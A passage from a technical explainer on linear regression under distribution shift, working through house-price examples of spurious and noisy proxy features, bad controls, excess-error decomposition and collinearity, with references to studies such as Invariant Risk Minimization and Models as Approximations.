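A proxy that looks redundant can get a nonzero coefficient if x also correlates with an unmeasured cause of the target. Suppose unmeasured neighbourhood wealth raises both floor area and price, and planning rules affect price only through the floor area they allow. With all variables standardised, suppose floor area has an effect of 0.3 on price, and wealth has direct effects of 0.5 on floor area and 0.6 on price. Regressing price on floor area alone then gives floor area a coefficient of 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6, twice its causal effect.

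Adding the permitted floor area, which has an effect of 0.6 on the actual floor area and is unrelated to wealth, raises the coefficient of floor area to about 0.77. The permitted floor area itself gets a coefficient of about −0.28. It explains some of the variation in floor area that has nothing to do with wealth, so wealth accounts for a larger share of what remains. Cinelli and colleagues call this bias amplification. The added feature is still useful for prediction in the same population, because a home that is large for its plot's rules is more likely to be in a wealthy area.

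### A proxy for a core feature measured with noise

Now suppose the analyst has only a rough measurement of the core feature. Let z be the true floor area, with variance 1, and let the target be y = z. The recorded floor area x is z plus noise of variance 1, and the heating bill s is z plus noise of variance 0.25. The two noise terms are independent of each other and of z.

The variances of x and s are 2 and 1.25. Their covariance with each other is 1, and so is each one's covariance with the target. By itself, x has a coefficient of b = 1/2. Regressing s on x also gives δ = 1/2, which leaves s̃ = s − x/2, with variance 1.25 − 0.5 = 0.75 and covariance 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 with the target. Hence

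γ = 0.5/0.75 = 2/3
a = 1/2 − (2/3)(1/2) = 1/6.

The coefficient of the recorded floor area falls to a third of its previous value. The training mean squared error falls from 1/2 to 1/6, because the heating bill measures true floor area more accurately than the recorded floor area does.

When several measurements of z have independent noise, the coefficient of a measurement with noise variance v is 1/v divided by one plus the sum of the inverse noise variances of all the measurements. The table shows how the coefficients change with the noise in x when the noise variance of s is fixed at 0.25.

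| Noise variance of x | Coefficient of x alone | Coefficient of x with s | Coefficient of s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.76 |

The proxy is redundant only in the top row. A noise variance of 0.1 in x, a tenth of the variance of true floor area, gives the bill a coefficient of 0.27. More data would not change these coefficients, because they are population values. Adding a second, equally accurate proxy would reduce the coefficient of x from 1/6 to 1/10 and give each proxy a coefficient of 2/5.

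Khani and Liang cite noisy or insufficient core features as one reason even the best possible model may need spurious ones. In *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023) tested a related idea with neural networks that classify points in a plane. One coordinate of each point depended on the label and the other on a second variable. In most of the training data, the label influenced the second variable. In the rest, they set that variable independently of the label.

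When the classes were well separated along the core coordinate, ordinary training relied little on the spurious coordinate. Accuracy on data without the link began to fall only when about 99% of the training data contained it. In another test, the classes overlapped, so the core coordinate could not identify every label. The networks then relied more on the spurious coordinate if they had few independent examples, and larger networks did so more than smaller ones. These were nonlinear classifiers, so the numbers do not carry over to linear regression, but the pattern is what one would expect from the formula for γ.

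In the floor-area example, writing a larger number in the listing would not raise the price of a home in this model, so the causal effect of x is zero. Its coefficient is 1/2 because true floor area, z, affects both the record and the price. Cinelli and colleagues explain that controlling for a variable affected by a common cause partially controls for the common cause. Adding the heating bill therefore moves the coefficient of x towards its causal value, from 1/2 to 1/6, and adding z itself would take it to zero.

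So the heating bill is a good control when estimating the causal effect of the recorded number, but it may be a poor feature for prediction. The model puts most of its weight on the bill, and the bill's relation to floor area changes if energy prices or insulation change.

### A consequence of the target

A spurious feature can take weight even if the core features are free of measurement error. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give an example in which the feature is a consequence of the target:

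- x₁ has variance σ²,
- y = x₁ + noise of variance σ²,
- x₂ = y + noise of variance 1.

In the housing example, x₂ could be the agent's commission on the sale. Someone compiling a table of past sales might well include it, even though it does not exist until the home has a price.

By itself, x₁ has the coefficient b = 1. Regressing x₂ on x₁ gives δ = 1, since x₂ is x₁ plus two noises. Those noises make up the residual x̃₂, which has variance σ² + 1. Only the noise in y contributes to its covariance with the target, which is σ². The update formula gives

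γ = σ²/(σ² + 1)
a = 1 − γ = 1/(σ² + 1).

With σ² = 10, adding x₂ lowers the coefficient of x₁ from 1 to 0.09 and gives x₂ a coefficient of 0.91. With σ² = 20, the coefficients are 0.05 and 0.95. The noise in y grows with σ² while the noise that separates x₂ from y stays at 1, so x₂ becomes a better predictor of y relative to x₁. With σ² = 10, adding x₂ reduces the mean squared error in training from 10 to 0.91.

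Arjovsky and colleagues treat these two values of σ² as two environments, or data sources that each have their own joint distribution. The coefficient of x₁ alone is 1 in both. The coefficient of x₂ alone is σ²/(σ² + 1/2), which changes from 0.95 to 0.98, and both coefficients change in the model with both features. Unlike in Shalizi's example, the smaller model, with x₁ alone, is the stable one. If x₂ no longer depended on y in the same way, the larger model's predictions could be arbitrarily far off.

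Cinelli and colleagues call a consequence of the target a bad control. If r is the correlation between x₁ and y, and q the correlation between y and x₂, adding x₂ multiplies the coefficient of x₁ by

(1 − q²)/(1 − r²q²).

For σ² = 10, r² is 1/2 and q² is 20/21, so the factor is 1/11, which matches the coefficient above. When r and q are nonzero and lie strictly between −1 and 1, the factor lies between 0 and 1, so adding x₂ shrinks the coefficient of x₁ but cannot reverse its sign. If x₁ has no effect on the target, its coefficient remains zero. Cinelli and colleagues say that an analyst can therefore still use the larger model to test whether x₁ has any effect.

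The coefficient shrinks because x₂ is a collider of x₁ and the noise in y. Among homes with the same commission, larger ones tend to have sold for less than their size would suggest, so the regression attributes some of the effect of floor area to the commission.

Selecting the data by a consequence of the target causes a similar problem, even if that consequence is not a feature. Cinelli and colleagues discuss why the average height of adult men in Britain and the United States seems to have fallen during the nineteenth century, even though economic conditions and childhood nutrition improved. Some of the data come from military records. Taller men may have had better civilian opportunities, making shorter men more likely to enlist. Looking only at soldiers would then bias the estimated relation between nutrition and height, though this bias can differ in size and sign from the bias caused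 by adding enlistment as a feature.

### What different definitions of "spurious" cover

Adding a spurious feature can leave the coefficients on the core features unchanged, or it can shift nearly all of their weight to the spurious feature. Part of the confusion arises because definitions of "spurious" cover different cases.

Bombari and Mondelli define a spurious feature as one that is independent of the target given the core features. Khani and Liang's spurious feature is a function of the core features, so it adds no information about the target. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious if people do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. Sreekumar and Boddeti similarly define spurious correlations as ones that fail under natural distribution shifts.

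| Added feature | Independent of the target given the core | Function of the core | Relation to the target can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated noise | Yes | No | Only as a chance correlation in the sample |
| Redundant proxy | Yes | Only if it has no noise of its own | Yes, if its link to the core feature can change |
| Proxy for a core feature measured with noise | Given the true value, but not given the measurement | Only of the true value, and only if it has no noise of its own | Yes, if its link to the true value can change |
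| Consequence of the target | No | No | Yes, if the process that produces it can change |

The definition by conditional independence comes closest to guaranteeing that least squares will give the spurious feature no weight, but the linear model must also be correctly specified. Neither condition requires the feature's correlation with the target to be stable. A heating bill that is redundant once floor area is in the model has a population coefficient of zero, however much energy prices change later.

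Under the definition by instability, a spurious feature's coefficient can be zero, as it is for redundant proxies, or nonzero, as it is for the x₂ of Arjovsky and colleagues, where it is 0.95. A proof that ordinary least squares ignores spurious features under Bombari and Mondelli's definition therefore does not apply to an agent's commission.

Conditional independence also depends on whether the core feature is the true value or the recorded one. In the noisy example, the heating bill is independent of price given the true floor area, but not given the recorded floor area, which is what the model uses. Measuring the homes more accurately would therefore reduce the weight on the bill, even if the bill didn't change.

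## How a change in the data turns fitted coefficients into prediction error

When the data change, the best coefficients usually change too, but the model still uses the ones fitted to the old data. The resulting loss of accuracy depends on how far the fitted coefficients are from the new best ones and on how much the features vary in the new data.

### The excess-error identity

Let w be the model's coefficients, however the analyst obtained them. The best linear coefficients in use are β′ = Σ′⁻¹c′, and their residual e′ = y − β′ᵀx is uncorrelated with every feature there. The model's own error is

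y − wᵀx = e′ − (w − β′)ᵀx.

Now square both sides and average over the distribution in use, writing E′ for that average. The cross term is −2(w − β′)ᵀE′[xe′], which is zero because e′ is uncorrelated with the features. This leaves

E′[(y − wᵀx)²] = E′[e′²] + (w − β′)ᵀΣ′(w − β′).

E′[e′²] is the lowest error that any linear model with these features could reach in use. The rest is the excess error, which comes from predicting with w instead of β′.

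The gap w − β′ is how far each coefficient is from its best value. Its product with the features, (w − β′)ᵀx, is the difference between the model's prediction for a home and the best linear model's. The excess error is the variance of that difference. With one feature, it is the squared gap times the feature's variance in use, so a wrong coefficient adds no error if its feature never varies. With several features, the excess error also depends on their correlations in use, because errors in two coefficients can partly cancel.

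The total error can also rise when the excess error is zero. If buyers start to bid more erratically, E′[e′²] rises, and retraining won't reduce it.

The identity assumes that the features and target have mean zero when the model is used. If their means shift, the model's constant term may also be wrong, which adds the square of the average prediction error to the total error.

Computing the excess error requires some target values from the new data, because β′ depends on c′. With those values, an analyst can estimate k = c′ − Σ′w, the covariances between the features and the model's errors on the new data. The gap w − β′ equals −Σ′⁻¹k, so the excess error is kᵀΣ′⁻¹k. It is zero exactly when these errors are uncorrelated with every feature.

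### Three sources of the gap

Let μ(x) be the target's mean given the features in training. Let β* be the coefficients that would be best in use if this function had stayed the same, so β* = Σ′⁻¹Cov′(x, μ(x)), with the covariance taken in use. The gap then splits into

w − β′ = (w − β) + (β − β*) + (β* − β′).

- w − β is the fitting error. It comes from a finite sample or from a penalty on large coefficients.
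- β − β* can be nonzero only if μ is nonlinear, in which case the best linear fit can move with the features' distribution.
- β* − β′ can be nonzero only if the relation between features and target has changed.

A covariate shift makes the last part zero by definition. But if all home prices rise by a fifth, μ becomes 1.2μ and every coefficient should rise by a fifth too. The excess error from keeping the old coefficients is then 0.04 times the variance of the best linear fit to the old prices. That is about 0.014 in the original house-price example, with price scaled to have variance 1 before the rise. The model also underestimates the average price until someone updates its constant term.

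The fitting error and the shift in the best coefficients add up to the total gap, but the excess prediction errors they cause need not add up, because excess error is quadratic in the gap. In Shalizi's example of an unrecorded feature, the best slope falls from 1.1 to 0.9. With unlimited data, the gap of 0.2 would add 0.04 to the minimum error of 1. But Shalizi drew a sample of 100 before the shift and got a slope of about 1.2, so the gap is about 0.3 and the excess error about 0.09. That is more than the sum of the 0.01 that the fitting error would add alone and the 0.04 that the shift would add alone. Another sample could err in the opposite direction and cancel part of the shift.

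### When new correlations do no harm

If the target's mean is βᵀx both in training and in use, then c′ = Σ′β for any new feature covariance matrix Σ′, and so β′ = Σ′⁻¹Σ′β = β. With unlimited data and no penalty, w = β as well, so **the excess error is zero however much the correlations among the features change**, and however strong they were in training.

The covariances with the target can still change a great deal. If the house-price relation is truly linear and the correlation between floor area and number of rooms falls from 0.8 to 0, the covariance of rooms with price falls from 0.5 to about 0.06. The coefficient on rooms in the multiple regression was already about 0.06 and remains correct. An analyst who saw only the covariances might wrongly conclude that the model needed refitting.

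R² is a poor warning sign for a similar reason. In the same example, the mean squared error stays at 0.64, but R² falls from 0.36 to 0.33 because the two features reinforce each other less and the predictions therefore vary less. Shalizi points out that for a correct one-feature model with slope a, R² equals a²Var(x) / (a²Var(x) + noise variance). With the slope and noise variance fixed, R² can take any value between 0 and 1 depending on how spread out the feature is.

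With a finite sample, a change in the features affects the error even if the relation is linear and stable. For noise of variance σ², the expected excess error in use is σ² times the trace of Σ′(XᵀX)⁻¹, which is the earlier trace formula with Σ′ in place of Σ. Eyre, Creager and colleagues (2023), in *Out of the Ordinary*, write this as a sum over directions in feature space, where each term is proportional to a variance in use divided by a variance in training. Noise in the training targets is the only source of error in their formula.

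In the earlier example with 100 observations and five core features, doubling every feature's standard deviation raises the expected excess error from 0.05σ² to 0.21σ². If the features are uncorrelated in the training table, new correlations among them don't change the expected excess error, because only their variances enter the trace. Strong correlation in training makes the expected excess error sensitive to new correlations.

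A penalty on large coefficients can keep the fitted coefficients different from the true ones even with unlimited data. If it shrinks a single coefficient from 1 to 0.8, the excess squared error is 0.04 times the feature's variance in the data where the model is used. Quadrupling that variance quadruples the excess error, even though the true relation is linear and has not changed.

### A curved relation

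A nonlinear relation removes this protection, because the best-fitting line then depends on the range of x even when the relation itself stays the same. For example, if y = x² with no noise and x is uniform on [0, 1], the least-squares line is x − 1/6. If x is instead uniform on [1, 2], the line is 3x − 13/6.

On [0, 1], the line looks excellent. Its R² is 0.94 and its mean squared error is 1/180, or about 0.006. If the analyst then uses it on [1, 2], three terms make up the error:

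- the minimum there, which is again 1/180,
- the excess error from the slope, which is 2² × 1/12 = 1/3,
- the squared average error, which is 1.

The total is about 1.34, roughly 240 times the training error.

Shalizi makes the same point with y = √x plus a little noise. The best slope is 0.80 for x uniform on [0, 1], about 0.72 for x normally distributed around 0.5 with standard deviation 0.1, and about 0.32 for x uniform on [2, 3]. In his simulation, R² was 0.92, 0.70 and 0.77 for the three samples. A single line fitted to all of them had an R² of 0.96, even though it was not a good approximation in any particular region.

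Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) state the general rule in *Models as Approximations, Part I*. Among joint distributions with the same mean function μ, the best linear coefficients depend on the distribution of the features if and only if μ is nonlinear. When μ is nonlinear, some changes in the feature distribution move the coefficients, but not every change does. For example, moving from [0, 1] to a narrower interval with the same midpoint leaves the slope of the best linear fit to x² at 1.

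Buja and colleagues trace the idea to a 1980 article by the econometrician Halbert White. They also credit him with a less well-known result about standard errors, which measure the typical sampling error of a coefficient. The usual formula assumes a linear relation and noise of constant variance. White's "sandwich" formula instead uses each observation's squared residual, and it remains correct in large samples even when the relation is nonlinear.

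When the target is not linear, the random positions of the training points contribute to the fitting error w − β. Two samples of five points from y = x² will generally give two different lines, although the target contains no noise, because the points fall on different parts of the curve. Buja and colleagues compared the usual standard error with the sandwich standard error, which allows for this variation, on data about homelessness in 505 Los Angeles census tracts. The sandwich standard error was 1.84 times the usual one for the share of industrial buildings and 0.58 times the usual one for median income, so the usual formula can be badly wrong in either direction. Even a correct standard error measures only uncertainty about β, the best coefficients for the training distribution, and does not account for a change from β to β′.

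Two studies with the same features, target and model can therefore find different coefficients without contradicting each other. Buja and colleagues suggest this as one reason why coefficients vary between studies in a meta-analysis. They also note that a model fitted over a narrow range may look correctly specified only because almost any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short distance. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) attributes the problem to a wrong model combined with random features, since "it matters where the regressors fall". *Models as Approximations II* (2016) extends the argument from least squares to other kinds of regression.

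With one feature, a histogram would reveal the change. With several features, Buja and colleagues warn that the change can be practically impossible to diagnose from summaries of each feature separately. For example, let x₁ and x₂ be standardised and jointly normal with correlation ρ, and let y = x₁²x₂. The best linear coefficients are 2ρ and 1. If ρ changes from 0.5 to −0.5, each feature's own distribution stays the same, but the best coefficients go from (1, 1) to (−1, 1). The old model's mean squared error rises from 3 to 7, while always predicting zero would give 6. If the relation were linear, a change in correlation alone could not do such harm.

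### The agent's commission after a shift

The remaining source of a gap is a changed relation, whose effect is clearest in the example where a feature is a consequence of the target. There, price y is floor area x₁ plus noise, and the agent's commission x₂ is y plus noise. With σ² = 1, x₁ and both noise terms have variance 1. The update formula then gives both features a coefficient of 1/2, so the model predicts (x₁ + x₂)/2, and its error in training conditions is 0.5. A model that uses only x₁ has a coefficient of 1 and an error of 1.

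Suppose agents switch to fees unrelated to the price, so that x₂ becomes independent of x₁ and y but keeps its variance of 3. The best coefficients are then (1, 0), and the gap is (−1/2, 1/2). The excess error is 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 3 = 1, in addition to the minimum error of 1.

A more extreme shift reverses the sign of the link between x₂ and y, so that x₂ = −y + noise of variance 1. The commission is as informative as it was in training, so the minimum error is still 0.5. But the best coefficients are now (1/2, −1/2), so the gap is (0, 1) and the excess error is 3.

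| Commission in use | Best coefficients | Minimum error | Excess error | Error of the two-feature model | Error with x₁ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Independent, same variance | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Sign reversed | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 1 |

The model with x₁ alone is unaffected because the relation between floor area and price never changes. But if the commission follows the same pattern as in training, this model reaches only half of the achievable accuracy.

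Less drastic shifts lie between these cases. Let x₂ = ky + independent noise, with the noise adjusted so that the variance of x₂ stays at 3. The error of the two-feature model is then

2 − 1.5k,

which gives the three values in the table at k = 1, 0 and −1. It reaches 1 at k = 2/3. **The link can lose up to a third of its strength before floor area alone becomes the better model.** At that point, the correlation between commission and price has fallen from 0.82 to 0.54.

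The threshold depends on what else changes. If the noise in x₂ keeps its variance of 1 instead, x₂ varies less as the link weakens, so its wrong coefficient adds less error. The error is then (k² − 3k + 3)/2, and the two-feature model has the lower error until k falls to about 0.38.

Both thresholds apply to a model that gives x₂ its full training weight. For a model with coefficients 1 − g and g, again with the variance of x₂ fixed at 3, the error is

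1 − 2gk + g²(4 − 2k).

For any positive k, this is below 1 when g is small enough. At k = 1/2, the commission helps as long as its coefficient is below 1/3. Lowering the coefficient from 1/2 to 1/4 keeps three quarters of the benefit in training conditions (an error of 0.625) and causes only a quarter of the harm if the link disappears (an error of 1.25). An analyst who suspects that a link will weaken can therefore reduce the feature's coefficient instead of dropping the feature.

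Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, analyse a more general linear regression of this type. Their spurious features equal the target plus noise, and the scale of the noise differs between training and use. They show that adding another spurious feature lowers the error in training conditions but raises the error in use if the scale changes enough. In the commission example, the error exceeds 1 only if the noise variance more than triples. If the noise decreased, the two-feature model would predict even better than it did in training.

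### Whether a better fit in training predicts better results after a shift

In these calculations, the model with the lower training error also does better in use under a mild shift, but does worse under a severe one. Most of the evidence on which case is more common comes from classifiers, which predict a category. Classifiers are usually judged by accuracy, the share of correct labels, so the excess-error identity does not apply. The studies below do not test least squares, and their numbers do not carry over to it.

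For several years, the evidence seemed to favour choosing the model that did best in training conditions. Miller and colleagues reported in 2021 that image classifiers' accuracy on shifted data rose almost linearly with their accuracy in training conditions, when both were suitably scaled. A large study by Wenzel and colleagues in 2022 found mixed patterns, but no case in which models that were more accurate in training conditions did worse after the shift. One explanation for these results was that real benchmarks contain only mild shifts.

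Teney and colleagues argued that earlier studies had missed such cases because they compared too narrow a selection of models. Their main test used Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting tumours, with shifted data from a different hospital. They retrained only the last, linear layer of ten pretrained networks, with ten random seeds and for one to ten passes through the data. They also trained sets of 24 linear classifiers with a method that pushes the classifiers in each set to rely on different features.

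For a given pretrained network, accuracy at the new hospital often rose at first with accuracy in training conditions, then fell. When Teney and colleagues kept only ordinary models trained for ten passes and plotted all the networks together, the decline was no longer visible, because these models all had nearly the same accuracy in training conditions. In four of five further datasets, they also found patterns in which one accuracy fell as the other rose, though some were slight and one dataset is synthetic. In the fifth, on hospital readmissions, the two accuracies mostly rose together.

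Teney and colleagues propose that the pattern depends on the size of the shift. Small shifts produce a positive relation, larger shifts produce an unclear or inverse one, and under extreme shifts, no model does well. The commission example behaves similarly as k falls. Teney and colleagues call their ordering informal and acknowledge that it is hard to estimate how often inverse relations occur.

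Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each dataset and recorded which examples from the shifted data each model classified correctly. They then searched for a subset of these examples on which models with higher accuracy in training conditions did worse. They used one group of models to find the subset and a separate group to measure how accuracy on it correlated with accuracy in training conditions.

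Their most striking result concerns chest X-rays, where models trained on four collections had to recognise whether a patient in a fifth had any medical finding. Across models, the correlation between accuracy in training conditions and accuracy on the fifth collection was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 of its 71,433 images, the correlation was −0.60. The size of the largest subset with a correlation of about −0.3 varied widely between datasets:

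| Dataset | Task | Approximate share of the shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Any finding or none | 75% |
| CivilComments | Toxic or non-toxic comments | 50% |
| Camelyon17, two hospitals | Tumour or normal tissue | 25% and 40% |
| VLCS | Objects in photographs | 30% |
| Terra Incognita | Animals in camera-trap images | 25% |
| PACS | Objects in sketches | 6% |

A search for negative correlations may find some by chance, an objection that Salaudeen and colleagues partly address. The correlation stayed negative on models that were not used in the search, even when the two sets of models contained different types of network, though its strength changed. Random subsets of images kept the positive correlation, and the most frequently misclassified images had a correlation near zero, so the selected subsets are not merely collections of difficult images. But because the procedure chose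 images to produce a negative correlation, the result doesn't show how often a model would meet such a subset in practice.

The strength of the claim varies between accounts. In the preprint, Salaudeen and colleagues call the positive correlation "often an artifact" of combining different kinds of examples, but in the abstract of the conference version they say only that it can be one. Jarvis, in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the model that is best on average could be the worst for 6 to 75 percent of the new data. Those percentages match the sizes of the subsets where the correlation is about −0.3. Such a correlation indicates a tendency across models and does not imply that the best model comes last.

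Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models without training them on these datasets. The models had positive correlations on the selected subsets, from 0.62 to 1.00. The researchers do not take this as evidence of robustness, because both parts of the data may have been equally new to the models or already seen by them.

An average error can hide the same kind of failure in least squares. Suppose the commission keeps its relationship to price for three quarters of the homes the model is used on, and becomes independent of price, with the same variance, for the rest. The two-feature model then has an average error of 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.875, while the model with floor area alone has an error of 1. An analyst who compares only the averages will choose the two-feature model, although it doubles the error for a quarter of the homes.

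## Why strong correlation between features makes the fit fragile

The excess error on new data depends on how far the fitted coefficients are from the best ones, and on how much the features vary in the direction of that difference. When features are strongly correlated, some combination of them barely varies in the training data, a condition known as collinearity. A large coefficient error along that combination hardly increases the training error, so the training data constrain it only weakly. If the correlation later weakens, the combination varies more, and the same coefficient error makes the predictions much worse.

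### An error that training barely reveals

Suppose floor area x₁ and number of rooms x₂ are standardised and have correlation ρ. An eigenvector of Σ is a direction v for which Σv = λv. If v has length 1, its eigenvalue λ is the variance of vᵀx. For two standardised features, the eigenvectors are

- (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 1 + ρ,
- (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue 1 − ρ.

The first direction measures the overall size of a home. The second compares floor area with the number of rooms, so it separates homes with a few large rooms from homes with many small ones. At ρ = 0.99, the variances along the two directions are 1.99 and 0.01, so the second is a low-variance direction.

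If the coefficients are wrong by a length a along (1, −1), the excess error is a²(1 − ρ′), where ρ′ is the correlation in use. As long as the correlation stays at 0.99, this is only 0.01a². **The same coefficient error costs 100 times as much if the features become uncorrelated, and 199 times as much if the correlation reverses to −0.99.**

For example, suppose the best coefficients are 0.5 and 0.5, but a model uses 1 and 0. Its predictions are off by (x₁ − x₂)/2. The excess error is 0.005 at a correlation of 0.99, 0.5 at zero and 0.995 at −0.99.

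Errors along (1, 1), by contrast, add less to the prediction error when the correlation falls. But these errors tend to be small, because overall size varies a lot in training, so the data determine its effect well. An error k in the covariances between the features and the target changes the coefficients by Σ⁻¹k, which divides the part of k along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue. At ρ = 0.99, this multiplies the part along (1, −1) by 100 and roughly halves the part along (1, 1). Sampling noise, a drift in one covariance and a nonlinear relation can all produce errors that grow this way.

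### Sampling noise

In a large sample, XᵀX is close to nΣ, so the earlier trace formula for the expected excess error of a correctly specified model becomes approximately

(σ²/n) tr(Σ⁻¹Σ′).

For two standardised features, the trace is the sum of one variance ratio for each direction:

tr(Σ⁻¹Σ′) = (1 + ρ′)/(1 + ρ) + (1 − ρ′)/(1 − ρ).

With σ² = 1, n = 200 and ρ = 0.99, the expected excess error is 0.01 if the correlation stays the same. It is 0.50 if the features become uncorrelated and about 1.0 if the correlation reverses, which doubles the total error. Reducing the excess error to 0.01 in the reversed case would take about 20,000 observations.

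A change in the features' averages can do similar damage. *Target-Aware Linear Regression Under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives the large-sample excess error of a model with a constant term as

(σ²/n)[1 + tr(Σ′Σ⁻¹) + mᵀΣ⁻¹m],

where m is the change in the features' means. In the example with 200 observations, an increase of one standard deviation in both floor area and rooms adds only 0.005 through the last term. If floor area alone rises by that much, the term adds 0.25. If floor area rises and the number of rooms falls, it adds 1.0, because the average home has moved along the low-variance direction.

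*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) derives a lower bound on the error of any estimator. The bound scales with the same kind of trace, but with Fisher information matrices in place of covariance matrices. For a linear model with normal noise, the Fisher information is Σ/σ², so the two traces are equal. With a large sample, a correct model and no further knowledge of the coefficients, switching methods therefore cannot reduce the worst-case error by much.

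### The variance inflation factor

The best-known measure of collinearity describes the same effect for one coefficient at a time. By the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, β̂ⱼ depends only on x̃ⱼ, the part of xⱼ that the other features do not explain, and its sampling variance is about σ²/(n Var(x̃ⱼ)). If xⱼ is standardised and the other features explain a share Rⱼ² of its variance, then Var(x̃ⱼ) = 1 − Rⱼ². The variance inflation factor is

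VIFⱼ = 1/(1 − Rⱼ²),

or 1/(1 − ρ²) for two features. At ρ = 0.99 it is about 50. With σ² = 1 and 200 observations, the standard error of each coefficient is then 0.50, compared with 0.07 for uncorrelated features.

Sundberg's (2002) encyclopedia article *Collinearity* describes the variance inflation factors (VIFs) as the diagonal entries of the inverse correlation matrix. For standardised features, the VIFs therefore sum to tr(Σ⁻¹), and the expected excess error if the features become uncorrelated is σ²/n times that sum. With two features, losing the correlation multiplies the expected excess error from sampling noise by exactly the VIF.

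| Correlation in training | Smallest eigenvalue | VIF | Condition number | Growth in expected excess error if the correlation reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 times |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 5.3 | 4.4 | 9.5 times |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 10.3 | 6.2 | 19.5 times |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 50.3 | 14.1 | 99.5 times |

The condition number here is the square root of the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. *Collinearity*, a 2013 review for ecologists by Dormann, Elith and colleagues, lists the usual warning levels as a correlation above 0.7, a VIF above 10 or a condition number above 30. Sundberg quotes a rule that a smallest eigenvalue below 0.10 indicates moderate collinearity and one below 0.05 serious collinearity. These rules can give different results. Two features with a correlation of 0.99 trigger every warning except the one based on the condition number.

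Pairwise correlations can also miss collinearity among three or more features. Dormann and colleagues give the example of soil, where the shares of sand, silt and clay add to 100%. Any two shares determine the third exactly, so Σ has no inverse, yet each pair has a correlation of only −0.5 if the three shares have equal variances.

### A small drift in one covariance

With unlimited data, sampling noise disappears, but small differences between populations can still produce very different coefficients. Suppose two towns have standardised features with ρ = 0.9, and floor area has a covariance of 0.6 with price in both. The covariance of rooms with price is 0.50 in the first town and 0.55 in the second. The formula for two features gives

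- coefficients of 0.79 for floor area and −0.21 for rooms in the first town,
- coefficients of 0.55 and 0.05 in the second.

Increasing c₂ by 0.05 changes β₁ by −0.24, because β₁ changes by −ρ/(1 − ρ²) times the change in c₂. The same increase turns the coefficient for rooms from negative to positive. If the features were uncorrelated, β₁ would not change and β₂ would change by only 0.05.

The effect of the drift depends on its direction. If the two covariances rose together, by 0.045 for floor area and 0.05 for rooms, β₁ would stay the same and β₂ would rise by 0.05. The coefficients change sharply when one covariance changes relative to the other, because the difference between them determines the fit along the low-variance direction.

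Coefficients can change a lot without causing a large prediction error. Using the first town's model in the second gives an excess error of only 0.013, because floor area and rooms still correlate at 0.9 there. An analyst comparing the two towns may therefore see very different coefficients in models that make nearly the same predictions in both. In a third town with the second town's best coefficients but uncorrelated features, the first town's model would have an excess error of 0.125.

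### A small nonlinear term

Shen, Cui and colleagues (2019), in *Stable Learning via Sample Reweighting*, show that collinearity can also magnify misspecification. They assume that

y = θᵀx + b(x) + noise,

where the linear part θᵀx stays the same in every dataset and b(x) is never larger than δ in absolute value. The noise has mean zero whatever the features are. If γ² is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, the least-squares slopes can differ from θ by a vector of length up to δ/γ, even with infinite data.

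The proof takes three steps. With infinite data, the slopes are

β = Σ⁻¹Cov(x, y) = θ + Σ⁻¹Cov(x, b).

Let g = β − θ be the error in the slopes. Then g = Σ⁻¹Cov(x, b), which is the coefficient vector from a regression of b on x. A least-squares prediction cannot vary more than the quantity it predicts, so

gᵀΣg ≤ Var(b) ≤ δ².

Since γ² is the smallest variance along any direction of length 1, gᵀΣg is at least γ²‖g‖², where ‖g‖ is the length of g. Combining the two inequalities gives ‖g‖ ≤ δ/γ.

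With centred features, the constant term is off by at most δ. Shen and colleagues do not centre their features but limit the length of x to 1. Their constant term can then be off by up to δ + δ/γ, so the error bound for all coefficients together is 2δ/γ + δ.

For two standardised features, γ = √(1 − ρ), so the slope bound is δ when the features are uncorrelated and 10δ when ρ = 0.99. The problem is hard to see in training because, by the middle inequality, the error in the slopes contributes at most δ² to the variance of the training predictions, however large that error is.

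The following example attains the bound. Suppose every home in the training data has one of two floor plans, and homes of any given overall size are split equally between them. In the spacious plan, standardised floor area exceeds the standardised number of rooms by 0.14, and in the compact plan it falls short by 0.14. This gives ρ = 0.99. Buyers pay 0.1 more than θᵀx for a spacious home and 0.1 less for a compact one, so δ = 0.1.

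With only two plans, a straight line fits this premium perfectly. Least squares adds 0.71 to the coefficient for floor area and subtracts 0.71 from the coefficient for rooms. These two errors form a vector of length 1, which is exactly δ/γ. The model's only training error is the noise, so a plot of its residuals would look fine.

Suppose the model is used on homes where floor area and rooms are independent and normally distributed. Buyers still pay a fixed 0.1 more or less, depending on which of the two standardised features is larger. The fitted model multiplies the difference between them by 0.71, so its mean squared error, excluding noise, is about 0.85. Using θ alone would give an error of 0.01.

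Many nonlinear terms do less harm than this worst case. If b depended only on the overall size of the home, it would be unrelated to the floor plan, and the slope error would be at most δ/√1.99, or about 0.7δ. An analyst usually does not know which kind of nonlinear term the data contain.

*Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies "misspecification amplification" for more general classes of models. It also assumes a limit on the misspecification that holds for every x, which guarantees that some function in the class predicts well both in training and in use, as θᵀx does here. Least squares fails in the floor-plan example even though a good linear model exists, because a bad one fits the training data about as well.

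### When the correlation lasts

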